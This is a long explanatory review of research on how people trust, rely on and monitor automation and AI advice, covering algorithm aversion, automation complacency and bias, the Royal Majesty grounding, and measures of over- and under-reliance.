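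The model was the better choice in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and nearly twice as large in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Even so, people who had watched both themselves and the model were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it work. This held in all four experiments that made the comparison. The published test statistics imply a correlation of between 0.12 and 0.38 between having seen the model and rejecting it, which is a small to moderate effect. Seeing a human's larger errors did not significantly put people off the human. (People accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts a little, according to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.)

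Part of the lost confidence was justified. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. Those who had watched it expected 15, so their beliefs were more accurate even though their choices were worse. Their mistake was in how they judged the model relative to a human. In the admissions experiment, people with no experience rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Among those who had watched both, the ratings were nearly equal, at 2.63 and 2.66, and most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

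Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. Everyone doing a task got the same advice, an average of earlier participants' answers, but half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from people. They measured how far each person's estimate moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses that a song will be at number 40 in the charts, is advised that it will be at 20 and changes the guess to 33 has moved 7 places out of 20, or 35%.

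| Task | Participants | Shift towards advice "from people" | Shift towards advice "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 30% | 45% |
| Forecast songs' positions in the US charts | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| Predict how attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 26% | 38% |

The gap is a little over 0.4 standard deviations for weight and attraction and about 0.75 for songs. It surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice by 14 percentage points.

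Logg and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, mainly because Logg's team measured reactions before people had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst's participants did not avoid the model either if they hadn't seen it perform. Other researchers have often cited *Algorithm Aversion* as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it never claimed to show.

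Trust in an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it is compared with. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people and gave no feedback. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of participants when the alternative was another participant's estimate, but by only 66% when the alternative was their own. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore people's overconfidence in their own judgement, much as in the pasteurisation plant.

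Trust may also depend on the kind of task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that presenting a task as more objective increases their trust. This fits earlier studies in which people preferred friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a recommender system's. It fits less well with the table above, where people preferred algorithms about as strongly for songs and attraction as for body weight. But a song's chart position is a fact about other people's taste, so a forecast of it can be right or wrong. Someone could, without contradiction, trust software to make that forecast and still prefer a friend's advice on what to listen to.

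People can still rely too little on algorithms. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice combined 314 earlier estimates. Participants would have done best to adopt the advice outright, but on average they moved their own estimates only 34% of the way towards it. Seventy national security professionals moved less than the public did, whatever the source of the advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, this made their forecasts less accurate. Logg and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why pilots resist algorithms. The comparison of pilots with students suggests the opposite, perhaps because those pilots had long experience of automation, while the security professionals were new to the algorithm.

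### How beliefs about one task affect the next

A navigation app does one job, but newer AI assistants correct grammar, answer questions and plan trips in the same interface. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied what people learn about such an assistant as they move between tasks. In the study, 240 American adults worked on ten problems in each of three tasks, in random order. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. For each problem, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct solution and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

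People changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose someone believes that the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. After one wrong answer, their estimate should fall by a tenth, to 63%. A typical participant would have lowered it only to between 66% and 67%. To work out how firmly people held their beliefs, the researchers asked them in advance how they would react to a right or a wrong answer. Many of these replies made no sense, so the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 of the 7,200 trials, but looser criteria gave almost the same result.

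Such slow revision seems to contradict the sharp falls in trust after a failure. Biswas and colleagues' figure averages reactions to successes and failures, so it may hide a stronger reaction to failures. Another explanation is that a small change in belief can reverse a decision. A person who rates their trust in the AI at 55 and their confidence in themselves at 52 would stop using the AI after losing only four points of trust. The choices in this experiment fit this second explanation. All else equal, ten more points of belief in the AI raised the odds of handing over a problem by about 21%, and ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%.

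People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those who finished a task with an estimate of the AI's accuracy ten points higher than others' started the next about three points higher. Some of this could reflect temperament, since people who said beforehand that they generally trust automation gave higher first estimates. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task predicted people's first estimate in the next, and the order of tasks was random, so experience must have played a part.

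As far as the participants knew, the same company's software performed all three tasks, and good work on one task is some evidence of good work on another. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict when they treat any carry-over of trust as irrational on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. The carry-over did mislead participants, but only because the script made performance on one task worthless as evidence about the others.

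Muir and Moray's operators generalised their distrust less widely. When they came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted its other functions less, but not an independent component in the same plant. The difference may arise because people extend distrust to everything they see as part of the same machine. Pumps and heaters are visibly separate, while an AI assistant has one name and one text box for everything. If so, when a company adds a chatbot to its navigation app, the chatbot's mistakes could make drivers trust the app's routes less.

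An automated system may also not gain trust by catching a human's mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course and an AI assistant visibly caught the mistake. People trusted the adviser less afterwards but did not trust the AI more. Each of the six versions had only about 26 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in trust in the AI. Still, it suggests that passengers who hear that automation caught a pilot's error might mostly conclude that the pilot was careless.

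### Does any of this apply to an app in daily use for ten years?

Most participants in these experiments briefly used an unfamiliar system and learned at once whether it was right. A driver who has used the same navigation app for 5,000 trips over ten years has seldom found out whether another route would have been faster. Drivers don't see most of a navigation app's errors, and Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see.

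The two columns in the table of successes and failures give very different predictions for this driver. If 95% of the trips went well, one more bad route would lower the statistician's estimate by about 0.02 percentage points. Under the other rule, a single failure lowers trust from close to 100 to about 60, even after a long run of good trips. Experiments with ten or fifteen trials can't show which prediction is more accurate for someone with years of experience. Lee and See warn that prolonged experience shapes trust in ways that laboratory results may not capture.

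Even if trust falls sharply, reliance may not. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose either the model's forecasts or their own for all ten forecasts, and forecasting unaided took little effort. A driver, by contrast, can ignore a navigation app on one trip and use it again on the next, and planning every route by hand is tiresome. The finding that people weigh their trust in a system against their self-confidence is more likely to hold outside the laboratory, because it has appeared with pasteurisation controllers, a navigation aid and an AI assistant. The size of the drop in trust after a failure is much less certain. Few experiments have used consumer products, and Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, noted that those few had not compared different kinds of technology within one study.

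A survey of people who have used a navigation app for ten years would overstate how forgiving drivers are in general, because it would leave out those who gave up on the app after a bad first week.

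## Why do people stop checking a system that almost always works?

Checking less is part of the benefit of automation. A driver who compared every turn with a paper map would gain little from a navigation app. Checking less becomes a fault, which researchers call complacency, only when someone checks a system less than its risk of failure warrants. To show that someone was complacent, researchers have to know how much checking was warranted, which is often the hardest part.

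*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of the problem. It is mainly about industrial plants but takes some examples from the cockpit. Designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable. They leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Operators need more skill than usual to take over because something is already wrong, but automation has removed the daily practice that maintained their skill.

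Monitoring an automatic controller is an odd job, because a company installs the controller to do the work better than a person and then asks a person to judge whether it is working well. If the controller weighs more variables, and faster, than anyone could, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the argument in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, where they say they think the other standard remedies, such as training, procedures and design, can also make a problem worse.

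### Attention fades when nothing happens

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and report its rare jumps of two steps at once. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour. Drawing on such studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for longer than about half an hour. Such a display therefore needs an alarm, and someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working.

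Many companies try to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings at regular intervals. Bainbridge doubted that this helps, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues that neither training nor willpower can overcome the decline. Attention lapses even in soldiers and experienced meditators, so he recommends designing systems that tolerate lapses. The paper is a commentary on earlier research, and its main claim, that nobody can be perfectly vigilant, is weaker than Bainbridge's. A lapse matters less when the fault stays visible for longer. A pilot whose attention drifts for 20 seconds can still notice a gauge that reads wrongly for ten minutes.

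### Other tasks compete for attention

Most people who supervise a machine have other tasks as well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this leads people to miss faults. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the design. Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. The computer did the third task, watching four gauges and correcting any that drifted out of range.

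Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and participants had ten seconds to catch any that the computer missed. For half the participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed.

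Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught 82% of the faults that the computer missed, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught 33%. The difference between the groups was not significant in the first block but was in all eleven that followed. When the researchers switched the automation off without warning in the last two blocks, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group. The computer missed an average of 4.5 faults per block in both conditions, so people and computer together dealt with about 95% of all faults when reliability varied and about 81% when it was constant.

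Parasuraman's team had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's theory that people who repeatedly meet something in the same form settle early on a view of it and stop questioning that view. Oddly, people whose computer missed seven faults every ten minutes watched it no better than people whose computer missed two.

When the gauges were the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught faults very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This is compatible with Mackworth's findings, because several faults every ten minutes gave people something to notice. Competition between tasks seems the better explanation for what people missed in this experiment, but it may not be for a pilot in the sixth hour of a quiet night flight.

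Professionals miss faults in the same way. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 flying hours caught more automation failures than people who had never flown, but they also became less watchful. In a realistic 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the device missed a conflict, far fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device.

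### An automated cue replaces the search for evidence

People can also show automation bias, which means accepting an automated cue instead of looking for evidence themselves, even when other evidence contradicts the cue. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, and errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong prompt.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator. Half had only the flight instruments, and the other half also had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed a response. When the aid gave no alert for an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Students with the aid also often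 followed wrong advice that the instruments contradicted.

The instruments in this experiment were always right, and people who read them without the aid made almost no mistakes, so the aid could improve accuracy only slightly but could reduce it a lot. When a task is hard to do without an aid, people may do better overall with a fallible one, even if they follow some of its mistakes.

Airline pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) used a simulator to test pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although no other instrument showed a fire. In interviews, the pilots said a warning alone would not be enough to make them do this. They also tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared. These false memories are a problem for accident investigators, who rely on crews'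 accounts of what they saw.

Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did, however, double-check more and make fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

The bias also occurs with newer automation. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did even worse.

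### The supervisor loses track of what the system is doing

Someone who notices a fault still has to understand it. Bainbridge observed that plant operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over by hand, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person controlling a process remembers recent changes, how they responded and what they expect next. A supervisor who has only watched may have none of this knowledge. Researchers describe such a supervisor as "out of the loop", meaning that they have lost track of the system's state and are therefore slow to take over.

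Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with an expert system (software that applies specialists' rules) that helped people make navigation decisions. When the system failed, people who had understood less of the situation took longer to decide. People understood the situation better if they had kept more control. The loss of understanding seemed to come mostly from receiving answers instead of working them out.

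Short periods of automation may do no such harm. In another experiment with the three flight tasks, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of them for ten minutes, then handed it back to the participants, and found no lasting loss of performance. The participants had not been watching closely, since they reported only half of the deliberate flaws in the automated joystick task and a quarter of those in the fuel task. But they had no fault to diagnose when they took over.

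Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a pump weakens, an automatic controller compensates by opening a valve further, and the readings stay normal until the valve is fully open. The operator then has to take over when the fault is already serious, without having seen it develop. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

### When is a check worth making?

Checking a system takes time and effort, and is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent outweighs them. If *p* is the chance that the system has failed, *d* the chance that the check would reveal the failure in time, *L* the loss and *c* the value of the time and effort spent checking, the check is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

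Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 trips, a check always reveals the failure, and each check takes a few seconds worth 5 cents.

| Loss if the failure goes unnoticed | Expected saving per check | Worth 5 cents? | Failure rate at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2 cents | No | 1 in 40,000 |
| $5 million | $50 | Yes, 1,000 times over | 1 in 100 million |

People who make a billion such trips will still have 10,000 failures. At $2,000 each, these cost $20 million, while checking every trip would cost $50 million, so nobody in this example is careless. An investigator who studied the failures would find 10,000 people who had not checked, but people also skipped the check on the other 999,990,000 trips, where it did no harm.

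A failure may be worth preventing even if no single user should check for it. If the maker halved the number of failures with a $1 million alarm, users would save $10 million.

The calculation also assumes that people know the failure rate, which they can't learn from their own experience. A driver who has made 5,000 trips without a failure can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a check against the $2,000 loss would be worth $1.20. The driver would need about 120,000 trips without a failure to be equally confident that the check isn't worth making. In practice, someone who stops checking relies on other people's experience, or on assurances from the maker or a regulator, and has to assume that the system works as well for them as for everyone else.

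### Is complacency just sensible sampling?

Neville Moray, who had supervised the experiments with the pasteurisation plant, argued in 2000 with Toshiyuki Inagaki that researchers had not demonstrated that operators were complacent. A person with several instruments to watch can look at only one at a time, and should look most often at those that change fastest or matter most. Even someone who does this perfectly will miss a fault that appears and disappears between two looks at the same instrument. To show that a person who missed a fault was complacent, researchers need to compare how often the person looked at the instrument with how often they should have looked.

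This fits the flight simulation well. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would have caught a third of them, about what the constant group managed. To catch 82%, they would have needed to glance every 12 seconds. The researchers had asked everyone to concentrate on the other two tasks, so glancing every 30 seconds could have been a reasonable way to follow the instructions.

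*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts the comparison that Moray asked for. It calculates the best way to divide attention in this kind of simulation and assigns a penalty to departures from it. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient with time. If trust in the automation had made them careless, their efficiency should have fallen.

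However, one result from the original experiment counts against Moray. The variable group had the same instructions as the constant group and faced the same average number of faults that the computer missed, yet caught more than twice as many. Their performance on the joystick and fuel tasks was not significantly worse. If extra glances interfered so little with the other tasks, the constant group had no good reason to skip them. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a small drop in performance on those tasks, but the improvement in catching faults was large. Rare failures can't justify the constant group's behavior either, since half of the group had a computer that missed seven faults every ten minutes.

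So the hindsight objection is strong against accident statistics but weaker against this experiment. A single accident can be harder to judge, because the people involved may have checked the system often and learned nothing from checking.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The following night, in clear weather, it ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

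The cable to the GPS antenna came loose within an hour of departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its heading. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship sideways by about half a nautical mile an hour for the next day and a half.

The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps and two small abbreviations on its screen, but the receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console. The installer had not used its connection for a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer of the automatic steering had not programmed it to read that mark, so the ship went on steering by the estimates as if they came from satellites.

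As a further safeguard, the steering system did its own dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But both devices were now making the same calculation from the same compass and speed data, so their positions matched and the alarm did not sound. Earlier GPS faults had usually set off the alarm, so the officers had come to rely on it and no longer looked for the abbreviations on the receiver.

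The crew still made some checks. Every hour the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, and the master came to the bridge several times to look at the plots and the radar map. But the officers copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, and the radar map used the same data. Nobody noticed the abbreviations beside the numbers, much like the problem Bainbridge had warned about with logs. In the formula above, *d* was close to zero, so these checks were almost useless however often the crew made them.

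The crew could have checked the ship's position against Loran-C, a second onboard navigation system that uses radio stations on land. After the grounding, Loran-C showed the correct position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that the crew had not deliberately cross-checked them.

Suppose a comparison took a minute of an officer's time, worth a dollar. It would be worth making if it had more than a 1 in 7 million chance of preventing the $7 million loss. The NTSB thought that three and a half years of reliable service, or about 30,000 hours, might have persuaded the officers that one source was enough. Even if the GPS had never failed in that time, the record would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 10,000 hours, and the officers had in fact seen it fail before. Moray's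 defence does not excuse leaving out a check this cheap.

As the ship neared land, the officers also began to overlook what they could see. The chief officer expected a buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place. He could not see the buoy because of glare from the setting sun, but he reported that the ship had passed it. The radar target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 nautical miles from the one he expected.

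His replacement, the second officer, had more warning. Lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. The next buoy never appeared, but he told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again did nothing.

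At that point, the general reliability of GPS was no longer a good enough reason to trust the displayed position. Suppose the second officer had started with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the position was badly wrong. Suppose also that a ship on course fails to find a buoy once in 50 times and sees such lights once in 1,000, while a ship this far off course always does both. Together, the two observations would raise the chance to about 83%. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats the observations as independent, but much more cautious figures would still have justified taking a minute to check the Loran-C.

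The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance first among the probable causes. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make such errors, and so lead companies to choose training or new procedures that don't address the cause. On the *Royal Majesty*, better training might well have changed what the second officer did about the lights. But an alarm that compared two copies of the same estimate had hidden the fault since Bermuda. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare independent position receivers, and that critical alarms keep sounding until someone turns them off.

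## How is trust calibration measured, and how well calibrated are people?

After the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, investigators found that its officers had relied on the GPS too much, but they could not tell from one accident how often other officers do the same, or how many ignore a GPS that is working well. To measure this, researchers have to compare people's trust or reliance with the system's actual performance, which they usually do in a laboratory.

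### Asking people and watching them

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. One of the most widely used, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has 12 statements about trust and distrust that people rate on a seven-point scale. Researchers can use the ratings to tell whether trust fell after a failure, or whether one person trusts a system more than another does, but not whether anyone's trust is too high, because a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate.

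Two questionnaires about trust may also measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, examined how answers to trust scales vary together and found two separate attitudes. Researchers also often adapt a questionnaire to their own experiment, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily invalidate the earlier testing that showed the questionnaire worked.

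Behavioural measures include how often a person hands a task to the system, follows its prompts or overrides it, and how long they leave it switched on. Eye trackers show how often someone looks at an automated display and how long they look away. When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far people move their own estimate towards it, as Logg and colleagues did.

But a count of how often people follow a system doesn't show whether they were right to. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works out how much people's accuracy can vary when they follow a system equally often. If a system answers two-thirds of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person follows it two-thirds of the time, the person could get anywhere from a third of the questions right, by overriding only correct answers, to all of them, by overriding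 only wrong ones.

### Comparing reliance with correctness

To judge reliance, researchers need to know when the system was right. The over-reliance rate is the share of the system's wrong answers that a person accepted, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the person rejected. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) defines the two errors the same way.

Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases. Person A accepts every answer and scores 90. Person B sets aside 15 of the system's answers, 6 wrong and 9 right, and works out those cases alone, solving 4 of the 6 and 5 of the 9. With the 81 right answers that B accepted, B also scores 90.

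| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Over-reliance rate | 100% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 10% |
| Score | 90 | 90 |
| Score if the system were right in only 50 cases | 50 | 68 |
| Score if the system were right in 99 cases | 99 | 95 |

The last two rows assume that B's habits and skill stay the same. An employer who looked only at accuracy would rate A and B equally, although A adds nothing to the system and would keep following it even if it failed completely. B does better than A when the system gets worse, but slightly worse than the system alone when it is nearly perfect.

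People with equal scores can also cause unequal harm. All ten of A's errors are wrong answers that A accepted. B accepted four of those and made six other mistakes while working alone. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much damage as any other mistake, A causes 100 units of damage and B causes 46. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that accepting a wrong answer is also the more harmful mistake in health work. A health worker who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may give the wrong dose, while caution is usually safe. With collision warnings, a pilot does more harm by ignoring a correct warning than by following a false one.

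A weakness of the simple rates is that a person who gives the same answer as the system may not have relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes cases where the two agreed from the start. Many researchers now ask people for an answer, show them the advice and let them change their minds. Suppose B had answered first and had been right in 5 of the 10 cases where the system was wrong, then kept 4 of those answers and dropped 1. On this stricter definition, B's over-reliance rate is 1 in 5, or 20%, which is half the earlier figure for the same behaviour.

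### Do people who say they trust a system use it more?

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports an experiment on this question at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. Seventeen Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flying hours each, worked on four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. The automation was 90% reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 70% reliable in the other two. The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general readiness to trust technology before the trials, and the 12-statement checklist after each one.

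Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they followed the prompts. The task made much more difference. The aviators handed over resource management 59 times out of 68 and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busier.

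The aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. This may have been sensible, even though it looks like poor calibration. Scores were about one point higher for each extra 10% of time the automation was on. If automation that was 70% reliable still did better than a person dividing their attention between four tasks, the aviators had good reason to use it at both levels.

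With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use, since a sample of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.4 between general trust and use only about a third of the time. But Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed earlier research and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* similarly reports that when stated trust falls, reliance doesn't consistently change. Trust may still affect use, since in the pasteurisation plant it predicted use well once Lee also accounted for operators' self-confidence.

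Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) at Tufts University plan to measure trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. *Quantifying Calibration* describes their design, but they have no results yet. About 100 Americans will play a game in which they sort shapes on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to a robot called Otto. Otto can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time, depending on the round. After every 20 shapes, the game will pause and players will report how much they trust Otto and themselves. The researchers could then compare, for example, trust of 70% and reliance of 60% with a capability of 50%.

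However, how much someone should rely on a system also depends on their own capacity, so players whose reliance matches Otto's capability may not be using it well. The game sets the belt's speed so that each player alone can sort 80% of the shapes. Suppose a player handles that share without mistakes, and Otto sorts 80% of whatever it receives. Giving Otto a fifth of the shapes gets 96% of all the shapes sorted, while giving it four-fifths, to match its capability, gets only 84% sorted.

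### Trivia experts with AI teammates

Most people in reliance experiments have no particular skill at the task and little reason to care about it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) instead studied 23 experienced trivia players competing in two tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel*. The players formed nine teams, which drafted teammates from 16 AI systems that were between 30% and 80% accurate. On bonus questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59% of the time.

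The teams seldom made either kind of error. When their first answer was wrong and an AI teammate could have helped, they missed the opportunity 3.9% of the time. When their first answer was right, the AI misled them 1.7% of the time.

Both averages include many easy decisions. In most of the cases behind the 1.7%, at least one AI teammate had confirmed the team's right answer. When neither did, teams gave up a right answer in 8 of 62 cases, or 13%. About half of the missed opportunities, 20 in all, came from 31 cases in which one AI teammate repeated the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one. The published counts are not fully consistent, since the two rates rest on 998 and 666 cases but the tournaments produced only 1,440 answers, so the difference between 3.9% and 1.7% shouldn't be given much weight.

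The low over-reliance rate also depends on the definition. In about half of all cases, the teams had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and they adopted an AI answer 96% of the time. The AI was wrong in roughly 27% of these cases, so the teams probably accepted about 190 wrong answers. Under the simple definition, each of these is over-reliance. Gor and colleagues count almost none of them, because the team had no right answer to give up. Their definition seems fairer here, since a suggestion that is usually right is better than no answer.

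These trivia teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, which is unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled earlier experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did no better than whichever of the two was better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that this result is too pessimistic because researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn. The trivia teams did learn during the tournament, and their success at picking the right AI teammate when the AIs disagreed rose from 27% to 75%.

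### Is over-reliance or under-reliance more common?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) calls over-reliance the most frequent error in studies of AI advice. According to Gor and colleagues, a 2025 review by Patrick Hemmer and others found that under-reliance is more common.

Some of this disagreement could come from whether errors are compared as counts or as rates. Person B rejected 9 right answers and accepted 4 wrong ones, so under-reliance was more common by count. But B accepted 40% of the wrong answers and rejected only 10% of the right ones, so B's over-reliance rate was four times the under-reliance rate. The more reliable a system is, the more chances people have to reject good advice, and the more likely counts and rates are to lead to opposite conclusions.

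Researchers have also measured over-reliance more often than under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance.

The same people can rely on AI too much in one task and too little in another. In another part of the trivia games, AI teammates could buzz in and answer without permission, and a team could silence one that kept getting questions wrong. Compared with the best moment in hindsight, teams acted too late (over-reliance) in 73% of these decisions and too early (under-reliance) in 18%. The early decisions were further off, by almost ten questions on average in a round of twenty.

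Other experiments have found large errors in both directions. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), 371 people used automated forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable to decide whether a school should close for snow. They relied on the more reliable forecasts less than they should have. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people typically rejected only 20% of an AI system's faulty advice. With a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback, people rejected 42%. The over-reliance rate fell from 80% to 58%, so such rates depend on the conditions of the experiment as much as on the people in it.

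### How far can laboratory results be trusted?

One obstacle is that researchers use terms inconsistently. Raees and Papangelis found three competing schemes for classifying how people respond to advice. When a person switches from a wrong answer to the system's correct one, the outcome is "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on the scheme. When both start out wrong and the person stays wrong, one scheme counts it as over-reliance and another leaves it out. Campagner et al. (2026) list several more formulas, including the share of correct advice that people followed and the share of disagreements in which they switched. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed attempts to improve calibration and concluded that the measurement methods often limited what the results could show.

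Most experiments also differ considerably from everyday use. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise and 7 simulated the AI. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026) argues that the field has largely neglected realistic decisions.

Automation also fails far more often in the laboratory than in everyday use. The Army's automation was designed to fail 10% or 30% of the time, while most people's navigation apps go months without a serious error. Researchers need frequent failures because they can only observe over-reliance when the system is wrong. They need about 100 failures to estimate an over-reliance rate to within 10 percentage points. That takes about 1,000 trials if the system fails once in 10 trials, but about a million if it fails once in 10,000.

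People who see a failure every few minutes probably stay more alert than people who haven't seen one for years, so laboratory studies probably underestimate how often people miss failures. This isn't certain, because more frequent faults didn't make people more watchful in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation. But even the rarer faults in that simulation were far more common than failures in a modern airliner.

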